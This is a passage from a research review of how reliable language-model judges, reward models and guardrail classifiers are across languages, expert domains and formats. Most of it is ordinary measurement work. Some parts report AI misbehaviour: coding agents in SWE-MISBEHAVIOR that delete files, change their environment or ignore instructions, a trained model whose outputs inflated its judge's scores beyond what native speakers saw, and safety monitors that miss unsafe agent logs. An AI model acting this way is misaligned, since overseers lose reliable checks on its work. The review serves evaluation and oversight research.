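- Chat uses conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked.
- Safety pairs a refusal with an unsafe answer to a harmful request.

Twelve graders averaged 68.9% on these pairs. Son and colleagues report that accuracy on Linguistics and Safety was significantly lower in low-resource languages, which have little training text, than in English and other high-resource languages. GPT-4o, a capable judge by 2024 standards, scored 69.2% on Language Hallucination. It often failed to prefer an answer in one language over the same answer with foreign words mixed in.

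Eight of the twelve graders scored below 50% on Safety, which means they usually chose the unsafe answer. That may reflect a tendency to favor helpfulness over refusal, which a grader could have in English too. The core sets also aren't strictly parallel, so the benchmark is better evidence that graders have trouble with these tasks than it is of how much the language contributes.

The scores have risen since. In tests by Anugraha and colleagues, Qwen3-4B reached 80.1% on MM-Eval, above all twelve of the original graders.

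### Absolute scores in low-resource languages

MM-Eval's sixth set, which is strictly parallel across 122 languages, measures something that pairwise accuracy misses. Each prompt asks for an example of a reading comprehension test. The good response is a real test that people translated into all 122 languages. The bad one makes no sense because it combines a passage, a question and answer options from different tests. The grader scores each response.

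Son and colleagues found that graders scoring the same test in different languages gave good responses lower scores in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, and gave bad responses higher scores. This narrowed the gap between the scores of good and bad responses.

Son and colleagues summarise this with a Language Consistency Index. For each language $i$, let $\Delta S_i$ be the average score of the good responses minus the average score of the bad ones. The index divides each of these differences by the largest one and averages over the $N$ languages:

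$$\text{LCI} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\Delta S_i}{\max_j \Delta S_j}$$

Suppose a judge using a five-point scale averages 4.8 for good responses and 1.6 for bad ones in English, and 4.0 and 2.4 in Swahili. The differences are 3.2 and 1.6, so the index is $(1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75$. A perfectly consistent judge would get 1.

This made-up judge might still rank every pair correctly in both languages, giving it 100% pairwise accuracy in each. But a developer who passes any response scoring 4.5 or more would pass typical good responses in English and fail them in Swahili. Grading against a clause usually requires a verdict on a single response, so it can have this problem even when pairwise accuracy is high.

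The index also misses uniform shifts in scores, because it uses only differences. A judge that scored everything in Swahili exactly one point lower would still get a perfect 1, even though the same pass mark would no longer work there. A developer who relies on a fixed pass mark needs to check the scores themselves in each language.

Son and colleagues also tested whether scores on their benchmark, *MM-Eval*, predict how useful a grader is in best-of-N selection, where a model writes several answers and the grader picks one. Graders that ranked higher on *MM-Eval* tended to pick better answers, but scores on English-only and machine-translated benchmarks were not significantly related to the quality of the answers picked.

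### Training graders in one language or many

A natural response to a grader's lower accuracy in Korean is to train it on Korean data. Hong and colleagues compared this approach with training on English data. They assembled 86,000 English preference pairs and machine-translated them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They then trained classifier reward models on the English original and each translation, using two base models with 3 billion parameters each, and tested them on translations of RewardBench.

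The English-trained models won all eight comparisons on average accuracy, by between 2.6 and 6.0 points. Hong and colleagues summarise the advantage as 3% to 4%. The averages conceal large differences between categories, as the results for one of the base models, Llama-3.2-3B, show:

| Test language | Training data | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | Korean | 69.6% | 58.8% | 80.9% | 60.1% | 67.3% |
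| Korean | English | 69.8% | 59.4% | 84.3% | 73.0% | 71.6% |
| Chinese | Chinese | 68.7% | 59.9% | 81.2% | 52.6% | 65.6% |
| Chinese | English | 54.7% | 64.0% | 82.6% | 79.3% | 70.2% |

Training in English raised accuracy on Chinese reasoning by almost 27 points and lowered accuracy on Chinese chat by 14. The other base model showed the same pattern. Someone choosing a grader for a Chinese chat assistant by average accuracy would therefore pick the wrong one.

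Hong and colleagues attribute the overall advantage of English training to its smaller effect on the base model. They fed each model the same passages in five languages and compared its hidden representations with those of the base model. English training changed the representations least, while Korean training changed them most and made them more similar across the five languages. They argue that a multilingual base model already represents languages well, so a reward model does best when training preserves those representations.

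That explanation fits the results, but the experiment doesn't rule out a simpler one. The English pairs were originals, and the others were machine translations. Translation may have damaged some pairs, especially those containing code or mathematics, which could explain why English training helped most on reasoning. The experiment supports choosing original English data over a machine translation of it, but doesn't show that English data beats preferences collected from Korean speakers.

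English training doesn't remove the transfer gap either. ArmoRM, an existing reward model that Hong and colleagues also tested, scored 90.4% in English, 80.1% in Spanish and 69.6% in Chinese.

Du and colleagues studied the same question with 81 training runs on decision models. Before this training, Qwen3.8 was 21.4 points worse in Tamil than in English and Gemma 4 was 3.9 points worse, so Qwen3.8's weakness in Tamil came from the base model. After training on 24,000 English items, Qwen3.8 was still 19.6 points worse in Tamil. Replacing 2,000 of those items with Tamil ones reduced the gap to 13.9 points, and replacing 8,000 reduced it to 11.9. Updating all of the model's parameters did no better than training a small added set. For Gemma 4, Tamil data made no detectable difference.

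Skills learned in English often carried over to other languages. When Du and colleagues added English mathematics problems to the training of Qwen3.8, its accuracy on Tamil mathematics rose from 55.7% to 84.3%, even though the training data contained no Tamil mathematics. The English additions also included examples of judging whether a passage is relevant to a query, but accuracy on that task in Tamil fell from 93.7% to 67.0%. In English it stayed within 3 points, so testing only in English would have missed the drop. English examples of toxic text didn't help in either language.

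Anugraha and colleagues went furthest in the other direction, training judges on 72 languages. Their judges, called mR3, read a written rubric along with the response and reason before giving a verdict. To build the training set, they had a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, grade each example in three ways:

1. The rubric and the reasoning were both in English.
2. The rubric was in the language of the response, and the reasoning was in English.
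3. The rubric and the reasoning were both in the language of the response.

They kept an example only if all three attempts gave the right verdict and a smaller model couldn't solve it reliably. They then trained models of 4 to 14 billion parameters on 100,000 of the remaining examples. On multilingual benchmarks, the resulting judges did better than GPT-OSS-120B, which is up to nine times the size of the 14-billion-parameter model they highlight.

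In the comparison of the three arrangements, English remained the best language for both the rubric and the reasoning, although training narrowed the difference. The hospital in Chennai therefore has some reason to keep its rule in English when the judge reads Tamil answers. Training also improved reasoning in other languages, including some with very little text available that were absent from the training data. This helps if Tamil-speaking staff need to read the judge's explanations.

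### Accuracy and consistency

Some studies measure whether a judge gives the same verdict in every language, which is different from whether the verdict is right. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) treated each language as a rater and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is similar to Cohen's kappa but works for more than two raters. The average was about 0.3, according to the review *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026), which cites the figure as evidence of inconsistency.

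That number is less alarming than it sounds. Fu and Liu gave the judges reference answers to grade, so the correct yes-or-no verdict was always "yes". Kappa behaves strangely when nearly every verdict is the same. Suppose a judge says "yes" to 95% of items in each of two languages. Chance alone would make the languages agree on $0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 90.5\%$ of items. If they actually agree on 93.4%, then

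$$\kappa = \frac{0.934 - 0.905}{1 - 0.905} \approx 0.3$$

So a judge could be 95% accurate in both languages, give the same verdict on more than 90% of items, and still have a kappa of 0.3. Readers need the accuracy figures to tell whether this happened.

Gureja and colleagues found that Gemma 2 9B was more accurate than Llama 3 70B across the 23 languages of M-RewardBench, at 76.6% against 71.8%. But Llama was more consistent, meaning its choices in other languages matched its own English choices more closely. Some of that agreement came from repeating the same mistakes. Consistency is still useful to a developer who has no labels in Tamil, because measuring it requires only translations. If the translation is faithful, a verdict that changes with the language must be wrong in one of them.

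Fu and Lu (2026), in *When Languages Disagree*, use such disagreements to improve a judge. Their method, the self-evolving multilingual judge, works without labels or further training:

1. The judge translates an item into several other languages.
2. It gives a verdict of correct or incorrect in each language, with reasons.
3. If too few pairs of languages agree, the judge reads all the verdicts and reasons and grades the item again.
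4. It stops when agreement passes a threshold or after three rounds.

The items were questions with a proposed answer, and half of the answers were correct. With Qwen-2.5-7B as the judge, accuracy rose by an average of 3.7 points across six datasets. Asking the judge to reconsider in the original language alone gained 1.4 points, so the other languages seem to add to the benefit of reconsidering. Stronger judges also improved on a test of causal reasoning, GPT-4.1 from 82.8% to 85.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 85.5% to 88.6%. Taking a majority vote across languages was unreliable, and it lowered Qwen's accuracy on that test from 58.6% to 49.0%.

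Fu and Lu also report higher consistency between languages, but some of those figures don't fit their accuracy figures. Before the method was applied, GPT-4.1 was right on 94.6% of items about how a story ends. If that is its average across languages, its verdicts in two languages can differ on at most 10.8% of items on average, because at least one verdict must be wrong whenever they differ. With half of the judged answers correct, kappa would have to be at least about 0.78, but the reported value is 0.29. The two figures probably describe different sets of verdicts, and the gains in accuracy are the more reliable evidence.

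When Fu and Lu allowed up to five rounds with Qwen on the causal reasoning test, consistency rose with every round, but accuracy peaked at the third and then declined.

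## Comparisons with native speakers and domain experts

A judge can give the same verdict in every language and still be wrong, so some researchers compare judges with people instead. They have native speakers, lawyers or other specialists grade the same responses as the judge, then measure how closely the grades agree. But these graders also disagree with one another, which limits how closely any judge can match them.

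### How closely people agree with each other

Human graders can disagree widely on law exams. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Hufeld (2024) in which 23 graders marked the same 15 German law exams on a scale from 0 to 18. For a typical answer, the highest and lowest grades were 6.5 points apart, and only 42% of grades fell within one point of the average for that answer. A language-model judge whose grade differed from one grader's by three points might therefore be no less reliable than the other graders.

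The same problem affects yes-or-no verdicts. Suppose two doctors each reach the correct verdict on 90% of the Chennai assistant's answers, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$ of answers. If a judge's mistakes are also unrelated to the doctors', its agreement with one doctor understates its accuracy, because the doctor is sometimes wrong. A judge that agrees with one doctor on 80% of answers would be right on 87.5% of them.

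A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, so human agreement is not a ceiling, though researchers often call it one. If each doctor is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a judge that was always right would agree with each doctor 90% of the time, more often than the doctors agree with each other. The human figure is better understood as the score another qualified person would get. If the doctors share some mistakes, perhaps because they trained together, their agreement will be high and a judge that avoids those mistakes will look worse than it is.

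The judge and the human graders also have to be compared against the same kind of reference. An average of three people's grades varies less than one person's grade, so a judge will usually match the average more closely. Comparing the judge's agreement with that average to one person's agreement with another would favour the judge.

### Native speakers of 47 language varieties

*MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges can tell how native-like a response is. It covered 47 language varieties, including Kenyan Swahili, Bengali and four kinds of English, but not Tamil. The researchers wrote prompt templates in English, and native speakers translated them and filled in local details, such as the name of a holiday. Language models then wrote two responses to each prompt in the prompt's language.

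At least three native speakers from the region graded each response from 1 to 5 on one of four qualities:

- Fluency covers grammar, clarity and coherence.
- Tone covers whether the response is helpful, engaging and fair.
- Localized tone covers whether the phrasing suits the local culture.
- Localized factuality covers whether the response is correct and complete for that place.

The study measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement, but it can handle any number of raters and missing grades. The native speakers' alpha averaged 0.84.

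In a pilot covering localized tone in five languages, 75% of pairs of ratings were within one point of each other. The figure rose to 84% after the researchers revised the prompts and grading guidelines. Agreement between people therefore depends partly on how well the task is explained to them.

Eight language models then graded 1,766 pairs of responses without any training on this data. When GPT-4.1 saw one response at a time, it gave the same grade as the native speakers 38.1% of the time. When it saw both responses to a prompt and graded each, this rose to 44.5%. Seeing both helped more with ranking, which the study derived by comparing the judge's two grades, counting a tie as a third possible outcome. GPT-4.1's ranking accuracy rose from 41.7% to 59.2%, and the other seven models gained between 10 and 18 points.

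Those percentages look less poor when compared with the agreement between native speakers. The table shows GPT-4.1's results when it saw both responses.

| Quality | Alpha among native speakers | GPT-4.1's alpha with them | GPT-4.1's preference accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | 0.86 | 0.90 | 69.1% |
| Localized tone | 0.83 | 0.85 | 65.8% |
| Fluency | 0.82 | 0.84 | 60.3% |
| Localized factuality | 0.84 | 0.76 | 37.8% |

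GPT-4.1's alpha is at least as high as the native speakers' for every quality except localized factuality, where it probably lacked the local knowledge. Disputed labels can't explain the drop, because the speakers agreed with each other about as well on this quality as on the others. GPT-4.1's preference accuracy of 37.8% is not much better than guessing among three outcomes, and none of the other judges exceeded 43.2%.

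However, the alphas may overstate how well the judges agree with the speakers. When o3 graded single responses for localized factuality, it matched the speakers' grade only 14% of the time. Picking one of the five grades at random would have matched 20% of the time, yet o3's alpha was 0.66. o3 may have consistently graded a point too harshly or too generously. Or the calculation may have included the speakers' agreement with one another, which would keep alpha high even if the judge did badly. Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that untrained judges fall short of human annotators.

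The results on tone are encouraging for clauses about manner, because the guidelines for a fair tone include not preaching. These results don't measure how much accuracy a judge loses outside English, because the models wrote different responses in each language.

After Whitehouse and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B as a judge, its preference accuracy was 82.1% in Turkish, 37.9% in Bengali and 60.0% on average across 47 languages. Most of the variation between languages could be chance, because the test set has only about 38 pairs per language. Even if the judge were equally good in every language, samples of that size would typically produce scores ranging from about 42% to 78%. A ranking of languages based on these scores would therefore be unreliable.

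The training results also bear on the earlier question of whether English data is enough. Hong and colleagues found that English preference pairs worked better than machine translations of them, but the results in *MENLO* suggest that labels from native speakers are worth collecting. Training on only the English pairs slightly lowered Qwen3-4B's average preference accuracy, from 57.1% to 56.5%, while training on all the languages raised it to 60.0%. The English varieties make up less than a tenth of the data, though, so some of the difference may come from training on fewer examples.

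### Languages in which nobody checked the judge

Many researchers use judges in other languages without making such a comparison. The review *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* examined 33 papers that used a judge in a multilingual or low-resource setting, all from the ACL Anthology, an archive of language-processing research.

| How the paper checked its judge | Papers |
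|---|---|
| Against human or other trusted labels in at least one language | 23 |
| Only for consistency, for example between languages | 2 |
| Not at all | 8 |

Three of the eight papers with no check used judges on low-resource languages, including Nepali and Yorùbá. The count of 23 is also generous, because it includes any paper with a check in at least one language. One team built a dialogue judge for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but compared it with human ratings only in English.

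The review also cites Watts and colleagues (2024), who studied ten Indian languages. Judges agreed less with people when scoring responses directly, particularly in Bengali and Odia. The judges may have been bad at those languages, but the labels may also have been less reliable. Whitehouse and colleagues list the agreement among people in that dataset as 0.54, against 0.84 in their own, although the two figures may not be the same statistic.

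To separate these explanations, someone would need to compare how well the judge agrees with speakers of each language, Bengali and Odia, with how well speakers of that language agree among themselves. The Bengali speakers in *MENLO*, who had detailed grading criteria, reached an alpha of 0.82, so low agreement between people isn't inevitable in Bengali.

### Lawyers and finance professionals

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) compares a language-model judge with experts in law and finance. For the benchmark, 182 professionals wrote 1,100 questions based on their own work or on what clients ask them. Each question has 10 to 30 yes-or-no criteria for grading a response, such as whether it discusses a section of the US tax code that is irrelevant to the question.

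To choose a judge, the researchers had two experts and three language models apply the criteria to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responses to 101 of the questions. Each grader made roughly 3,500 decisions, given the benchmark's average of about 18 criteria per question. The table gives each model's average agreement with the two experts, and the experts' agreement with each other. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall into one score for the "yes" verdicts and another for the "no" verdicts, then averages the two.

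| Grader | Cohen's kappa | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |

The two better judges score slightly higher than the expert on kappa and slightly lower on macro-F1, so the results are best read as a tie. A kappa of 0.60 might look mediocre without the experts' figure for comparison. If half the criteria were satisfied, it would mean agreement on 80% of decisions, and the experts themselves would have disagreed on about one decision in five, even though the criteria were supposed to be objective.

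The study provides weaker evidence about whether judges understand law or finance. Each criterion had to contain all the information needed to apply it, so the experts who wrote the criteria supplied much of the specialist knowledge. For the hospital, a similar criterion would be "tells the patient that one swollen calf after a long flight needs a same-day visit". A judge could apply that without the medical knowledge that the hospital's actual rule requires.

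### Replacing a grader of German law exams

Grading a whole legal argument leaves more room for interpretation than checking a list of facts. Nagl and colleagues tested language-model judges on German legal exam problems that require the writer to identify the relevant rule, define its terms, apply them to the facts and reach a conclusion. Each judge received the problem, a reference solution and a rubric dividing 100 points among ten aspects of the answer.

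The researchers compared judges with people on 45 solutions to 15 problems. For each problem, a person working without AI wrote one solution, a person using AI wrote another, and a language model wrote the third. Three reviewers from a pool of five graded each solution blind, and the problem's author also graded it.

Scores from the main judge, GPT-5.4-mini, correlated at 0.76 with the average of the three reviewers' scores. Those averages have an estimated reliability of 0.84, so even perfect grades would correlate with them at only about 0.92, the square root of 0.84. The judge's scores differed from the reviewers' averages by 10.8 points on average, while the highest and lowest of the three reviewers' scores were typically 23.9 points apart.

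To decide whether the judge could replace a reviewer, Nagl and colleagues used a substitution test devised by Calderon and colleagues (2025):

1. Set one reviewer aside.
2. On each solution that this reviewer graded, compare the reviewer's grade and the judge's grade with those of the remaining reviewers.
3. Count the judge as a match for the reviewer if it agrees with the others about as well, allowing a fixed margin and testing for statistical significance.
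4. Repeat this for every reviewer. The judge passes if it matches at least half of them.

On solutions that people wrote, with or without AI, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 each matched three of the five reviewers and passed. The other four judges failed.

The researchers also compared the judge with each reviewer by how far their grades were from the author's. GPT-5.4-mini again matched three of five reviewers on the human-written solutions. It matched none on the model-written solutions, and the other judges' results fell similarly.

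This matters because developers mostly use judges to grade text from language models. The test on students' answers wouldn't have revealed the problem, so a judge that passed it might seem ready to grade an assistant's answers.

The evidence that judges are worse on model-written text is weak. There were only 15 model-written solutions, so each reviewer graded nine of them on average, compared with 18 human-written ones. The judge has to match each reviewer by a statistically significant margin, which is harder with fewer solutions even if the judge is equally good. GPT-5.4-mini's correlation with the reviewers also fell from 0.76 to 0.64, but with 15 solutions the 95% interval around 0.64 is roughly 0.2 to 0.9. The pass on human-written solutions is also uncertain, since Nagl and colleagues give an interval of 15% to 95% for the share of reviewers that the judge matches.

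One possible reason for a real drop is that the judge relies on the reference solution. Nagl and colleagues report that the judge sometimes disagrees with people about answers that reach their conclusion by a different route from the reference. If language models take unfamiliar routes more often than students do, the judge would have more trouble with the models' answers.

### When the grading rules leave a question open

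Low agreement between experts can come from a few hard cases rather than general noise. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three examiners from Thailand's bar exam grade 15 essay answers, five for each of three questions. They gave 26 language models the same material as the examiners: the question, the official grading rules, the reference answer and the candidate's answer.

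Agreement among the three examiners was low, with an alpha of only 0.36. Among three of the judges, which the researchers had picked in advance for closer study, alpha was 0.77.

| Answers | Alpha among examiners | Alpha among the three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Questions 1 and 3 (10 answers) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Question 2 (5 answers) | −0.34 | 0.68 |
| All 15 answers | 0.36 | 0.77 |

The examiners disagreed most about three answers to the second question. All three reached the right conclusion but didn't cite section 1023/1 of the civil code, the exception that decides the case. The official rules give 0 or 1 point to a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7 or 8 to one with good reasoning, but they don't specify how to score an answer with this omission. One examiner gave the three answers 1, 1 and 2, while the other two examiners gave them between 6 and 8.

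The three judges noticed the missing section in every one of these answers, so they disagreed with the strict examiner only about how much it mattered. None of the 26 judges consistently scored the answers as low as that examiner did. 22 of them gave an average of 5 or more points, and Akarajaradwong and colleagues describe this as convergence on the majority's reading.

That description is a little too strong, at least for the three judges studied closely. Their scores on the disputed answers average 5.9, compared with 6.9 for the two lenient examiners and 5.1 for all three examiners together. The judges were about as close to a compromise between the two readings as to the majority's reading. A score of 5.5 matches neither group of examiners, though it may look reasonable.

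The evidence comes from one type of omission on one question and a single dissenting examiner, but it shows that agreement among judges can't establish that a verdict is right. A developer who chooses the judge that agrees best with a panel will also tend to favour the panel's majority wherever the rule is unclear. A clause such as "Be rationally optimistic" probably has many such cases. The developer can settle them by deciding which reading is correct and writing it into the clause, but a better judge can't make that decision for them.

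### Strict and lenient mistakes

None of the agreement figures shows whether a judge is too strict or too lenient. The judge in the earlier example of 200 responses missed 10 of the 40 violations, wrongly flagged 16 compliant responses, and had a kappa of 0.62. A stricter judge that missed no violations but wrongly flagged 31 compliant responses would also have a kappa of 0.62. A hospital would probably prefer the stricter judge, since a missed violation could harm a patient and a false alarm wastes a few minutes of someone's time.

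In the studies with native speakers, the judges' reported errors tend to be too lenient. The multilingual review cites research in nine languages, which found that GPT-4 tended to give higher scores than people when their scores differed. This tendency was strongest in lower-resource languages and those with non-Latin scripts.

Whitehouse and colleagues found a related problem when they trained another model, Qwen3-4B, to write responses that their judge scored highly. They asked native speakers in ten languages to compare the model's responses before and after training. A different judge, trained on the same human grades, also scored the responses.

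| Grader | Average score before training | Average score after training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 3.31 | 3.67 | 0.36 |
| Judge | 3.36 | 4.22 | 0.86 |

The judge and the native speakers gave nearly the same average score to the original responses, so the judge would have looked well calibrated if the researchers had checked it only on those. On the responses produced after training, the judge's average was more than half a point higher than the native speakers'. Training had improved the responses but also moved them towards what judges reward. The researchers suggest that judges may favour a caricature of native style.

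The legal studies don't show the same tendency. GPT-5.4-mini's scores on the German exams were within 0.01 points of the reviewers' scores on average, and it was slightly harsh on solutions whose wording closely followed the reference. In Thailand, the three model judges' overall averages fell between those of the strict examiner and the two lenient ones. A developer therefore can't apply a standard correction for bias, and has to count missed violations and false alarms separately for each judge and type of response.

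### Does specialist content make judges less accurate?

The studies of law and finance don't clearly show that judges do worse in a specialist field. The better judges in *PRBench* matched the experts. On two of the three Thai questions, the judges agreed with one another as closely as the examiners did. None of the legal studies tested the same judges on ordinary chat in the same way, so we can't calculate a transfer gap from them. They do show that a judge's agreement with experts can look low in a specialist field because the experts disagree with one another.

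All three legal studies also helped the judge considerably by providing detailed criteria or a reference answer. The Thai study illustrates how much this may matter. Eight of the models that served as judges had also sat the exam, and the examiners graded their answers without knowing that any language models had taken part. Grok 4.1 Fast came last of the eight, with 8 points out of 30, when a pass is usually 15. Yet by the study's measure, it was the judge most closely aligned with the majority group. A model that couldn't write a good answer could still grade like the other judges when it was given the official answer.

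Two of the studies tested GPT-4.1 as a judge. In the first, the criteria supplied the relevant legal or financial knowledge, and GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts as well as they agreed with each other. In the second, it had to judge facts about local life from its own knowledge, and it did little better than chance at picking the response native speakers preferred, although those speakers agreed well among themselves. The two tests differ in other ways, including language, but the results suggest that missing knowledge causes more trouble than specialist subject matter.

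If that's right, the hospital can make the judge's task easier by attaching a list of urgent symptoms to its rule. Tamil-speaking doctors would still need to grade some answers about unlisted symptoms, with at least two doctors per answer, to check how well the judge grades without the list's help.

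## Experiments that change the format of the response or the question

The developer in Chennai can change what the judge reads while keeping the language, the medicine and the rule the same. The assistant's answers might gain headings and bullet points, or the judge might get a whole conversation instead of a single reply. These changes test whether the judge reacts to features that shouldn't matter. The developer can also change the question from "which of these two answers is better?" to "does this answer comply?" The new question can require the judge to know something the old one didn't, such as how good an answer has to be to pass.

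### Rewording and reformatting the same responses

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 transformations to RewardBench, each meant to preserve which response is better. Some are mechanical, such as putting quotation marks around the text. Others imitate ordinary noise, such as typos, and the rest target code, mathematics or safety.

One prompt asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. The chosen response is "Dolphin and shark", and the rejected one gives too many by listing sharks, whales and dolphins. The paraphrased prompt asks for two species that inhabit the sea. Its chosen response is "Shark and dolphin", and its rejected one says the ocean is home to a variety of creatures and lists the same three. A grader that picked the two-animal response in the original version should pick it again in the paraphrased one.

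Wu and colleagues tested ten of the top reward models on RewardBench, of which seven were classifiers and three were generative. Both types did worse on transformed versions of the benchmark, and some transformations pushed accuracy below 50%. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the correct solution always puts its final answer in a box, and the incorrect one always puts it under an "Answer" heading. One simple transformation swapped these formats, which cut accuracy from over 95% to 73% in one case. The original score therefore came partly from recognising the box, so some of the transfer gap exists because that score was inflated.

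Wu and colleagues also trained two versions of a reward model, one of them regularised with an extra penalty for giving a text and its paraphrase different scores.

| Category | Standard, original pairs | Standard, transformed pairs | Regularised, original pairs | Regularised, transformed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
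| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

Some of the standard model's large drops came from deliberately hostile changes, such as adding the comment "bad" to every line of a correct program and "good" to every line of a faulty one. With paraphrasing alone, the standard model dropped about 5 points on both chat and reasoning, 6.6 on Chat Hard and 11.8 on safety. If a developer's assistant only changes its phrasing, the loss will probably be closer to those figures.

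Regularisation roughly halved the drop on Chat and Chat Hard but also lowered accuracy on the original pairs. On safety, the regularised model had a smaller transfer gap but was less accurate on both the original and the transformed pairs.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, tried to make reward models ignore irrelevant features without listing those features in advance. Their method adds two kinds of training pair:

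- A language model names the qualities that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites an answer to be better or worse on one of them. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.
- Two answers appear under an unrelated question, and the reward model learns to score them as a tie. If two explanations of photosynthesis appear under a question about tax, neither is any use, so a preference for the longer one can't be a preference for a better answer.

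Srivastava and colleagues report that their method raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%, with gains of up to 13.2% on safety and 7.2% on reasoning. They also report better robustness on the transformed pairs from Wu and colleagues.

Length does matter under OpenAI's refusal clause, however, so a reward model that has learned to ignore length could be worse at applying that clause. The same method might still work if the list of qualities came from the clause itself.

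### Solutions by students and by models

The author of a response can matter even when the task and the marking scheme stay the same. For *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 224 solutions that high-school students wrote to 14 mathematics problems in exams. They then had language models of varying ability write another 224 solutions to the same problems as if they were students. Human experts marked both sets in the same way, and four judges scored them using reference solutions and step-by-step rubrics.

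| Judge | Same mark as expert, model-written | Same mark as expert, student-written | Off by 2 or more, model-written | Off by 2 or more, student-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.6% | 37.7% | 12.8% | 28.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 57.8% | 37.9% | 17.4% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.6% | 33.9% | 26.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37.4% | 25.9% | 43.4% | 48.7% |

All four judges did better on the models' solutions than on the students'. Ambiguous rubrics don't explain the poor results on students' work, because when a second person marked 50 of the students' solutions, the two sets of marks matched 82% of the time and never differed by two points or more.

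Mao and colleagues think the gap arises because the two sets contain different mistakes. They found that the models' errors fell into a few predictable patterns, while the students' errors were more varied and the students' next steps were harder for a language model to predict. Changing the surface style of the solutions did not close the gap, which fits this explanation. Software also transcribed the students' solutions from handwriting, so remaining transcription errors may have made some harder to mark.

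Gemini often graded too leniently in the 64 cases where its score for a student's work was off by two or more points. In 26 of them, it differed from the human markers on how serious an error was, and often gave partial credit that they refused. In another 20, it penalized gaps in the logic too lightly.

The German law exams gave the opposite result, but that study had only 15 model-written solutions. The mathematics study had 224 model-written and 224 human-written solutions, and the difference went the same way for four judges. Its result is encouraging for developers who grade a model's answers. It also means that a judge's accuracy on model-written text may overstate its accuracy on text written by people, such as patients' descriptions of their symptoms.

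### Conversations, action logs and new interfaces

Some AI systems are agents, which can edit files or book appointments as well as answer questions. A judge of an agent may have to read a log of everything the agent did. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents about 7,400 tasks and looked for 11 kinds of misbehaviour.

Programs detect seven of these by analysing the files, for example by checking whether the agent deleted something it shouldn't have. A language-model judge decides the other four: whether the agent read the wrong files, changed its computing environment unnecessarily, wasted resources or failed to follow its instructions. The final files may not reveal these four, so the judge compares the agent's log with a list of requirements.

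On the code-writing tasks, the judge decided that Claude Code had failed to follow instructions in 1.0% of runs, and that the agent Agno, running GPT-5, had failed in 70.8%. These figures show only a little about the judge's accuracy. It wrongly flagged at most 1.0% of Claude Code's runs, but it could have missed any number of real failures. *Catching One in Five*, the study of agents that handle transactions, gives some reason to worry about missed failures.

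The benchmark makes it possible to test this without human labelling, because its programs already determine whether an agent changed an unrelated file. If the judge answered the same question from the log alone, comparing its answers with the programs' results would give its sensitivity and specificity. This would test whether the judge can find an event in a long log, but not whether it can apply a clause that calls for interpretation.

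Judges also make mistakes when part of the record is missing. *PERSEVALBENCH* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges can tell when an assistant appropriately uses what a user said earlier. In one of its 403 scenarios, a user insists on a fully online college programme, then later says a hybrid one would be fine. A response that still recommends only online programmes is wrong. Each scenario has one right response and one with a planted error, and the conversations average 27 turns.

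On a sample of 50 scenarios, judges that saw the whole conversation wrongly flagged 12.4% of the correct responses. That rose to 67.6% when the researchers deleted the relevant turns, but only to 14.4% when they deleted the same number of irrelevant turns. The judges caught 60.8% of errors without the relevant turns and 64.4% with them. A developer who trims old messages to save money could therefore see little change in the number of violations caught but many more false alarms.

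The largest failures come from guardrail classifiers, which usually learn from prompts and single responses. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) measured them by F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are right) with sensitivity. Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, a small open guardrail, scored between 65.5% and 86.0% on eight tests in familiar formats, but 9.8% on ATBench, a set of agents' action logs. A version with almost seven times as many parameters scored 8.3% on the logs. The smaller model's confidence was also a poor guide to its accuracy on the logs, where the average gap between the two was 49 points, compared with under 10 points on each familiar test.

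Pham and colleagues then took 1,000 safety cases and presented each in several formats, including a prompt, a conversation and an agent's log. They trained the guardrail to represent different versions of the same case similarly. Its score on ATBench rose to 66.4%, close to GPT-5.2's 66.5%, while its scores on the familiar tests barely changed. When trained without the part that makes these representations similar, it scored 42.6%.

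The improvement may be less impressive than it looks. F1 gives no credit for passing safe cases. If half of the logs are unsafe, a guardrail that flags every log has a precision of 50% and a sensitivity of 100%, which gives an F1 of 67%. A score of 66.4% shows that the guardrail has stopped passing nearly everything, but not that it separates safe logs from unsafe ones well. ATBench's cases also differ from those in the familiar tests, so the original collapse may not be entirely due to format. (Two further tests in the study changed the safety policy as well, so they say even less about format alone.)

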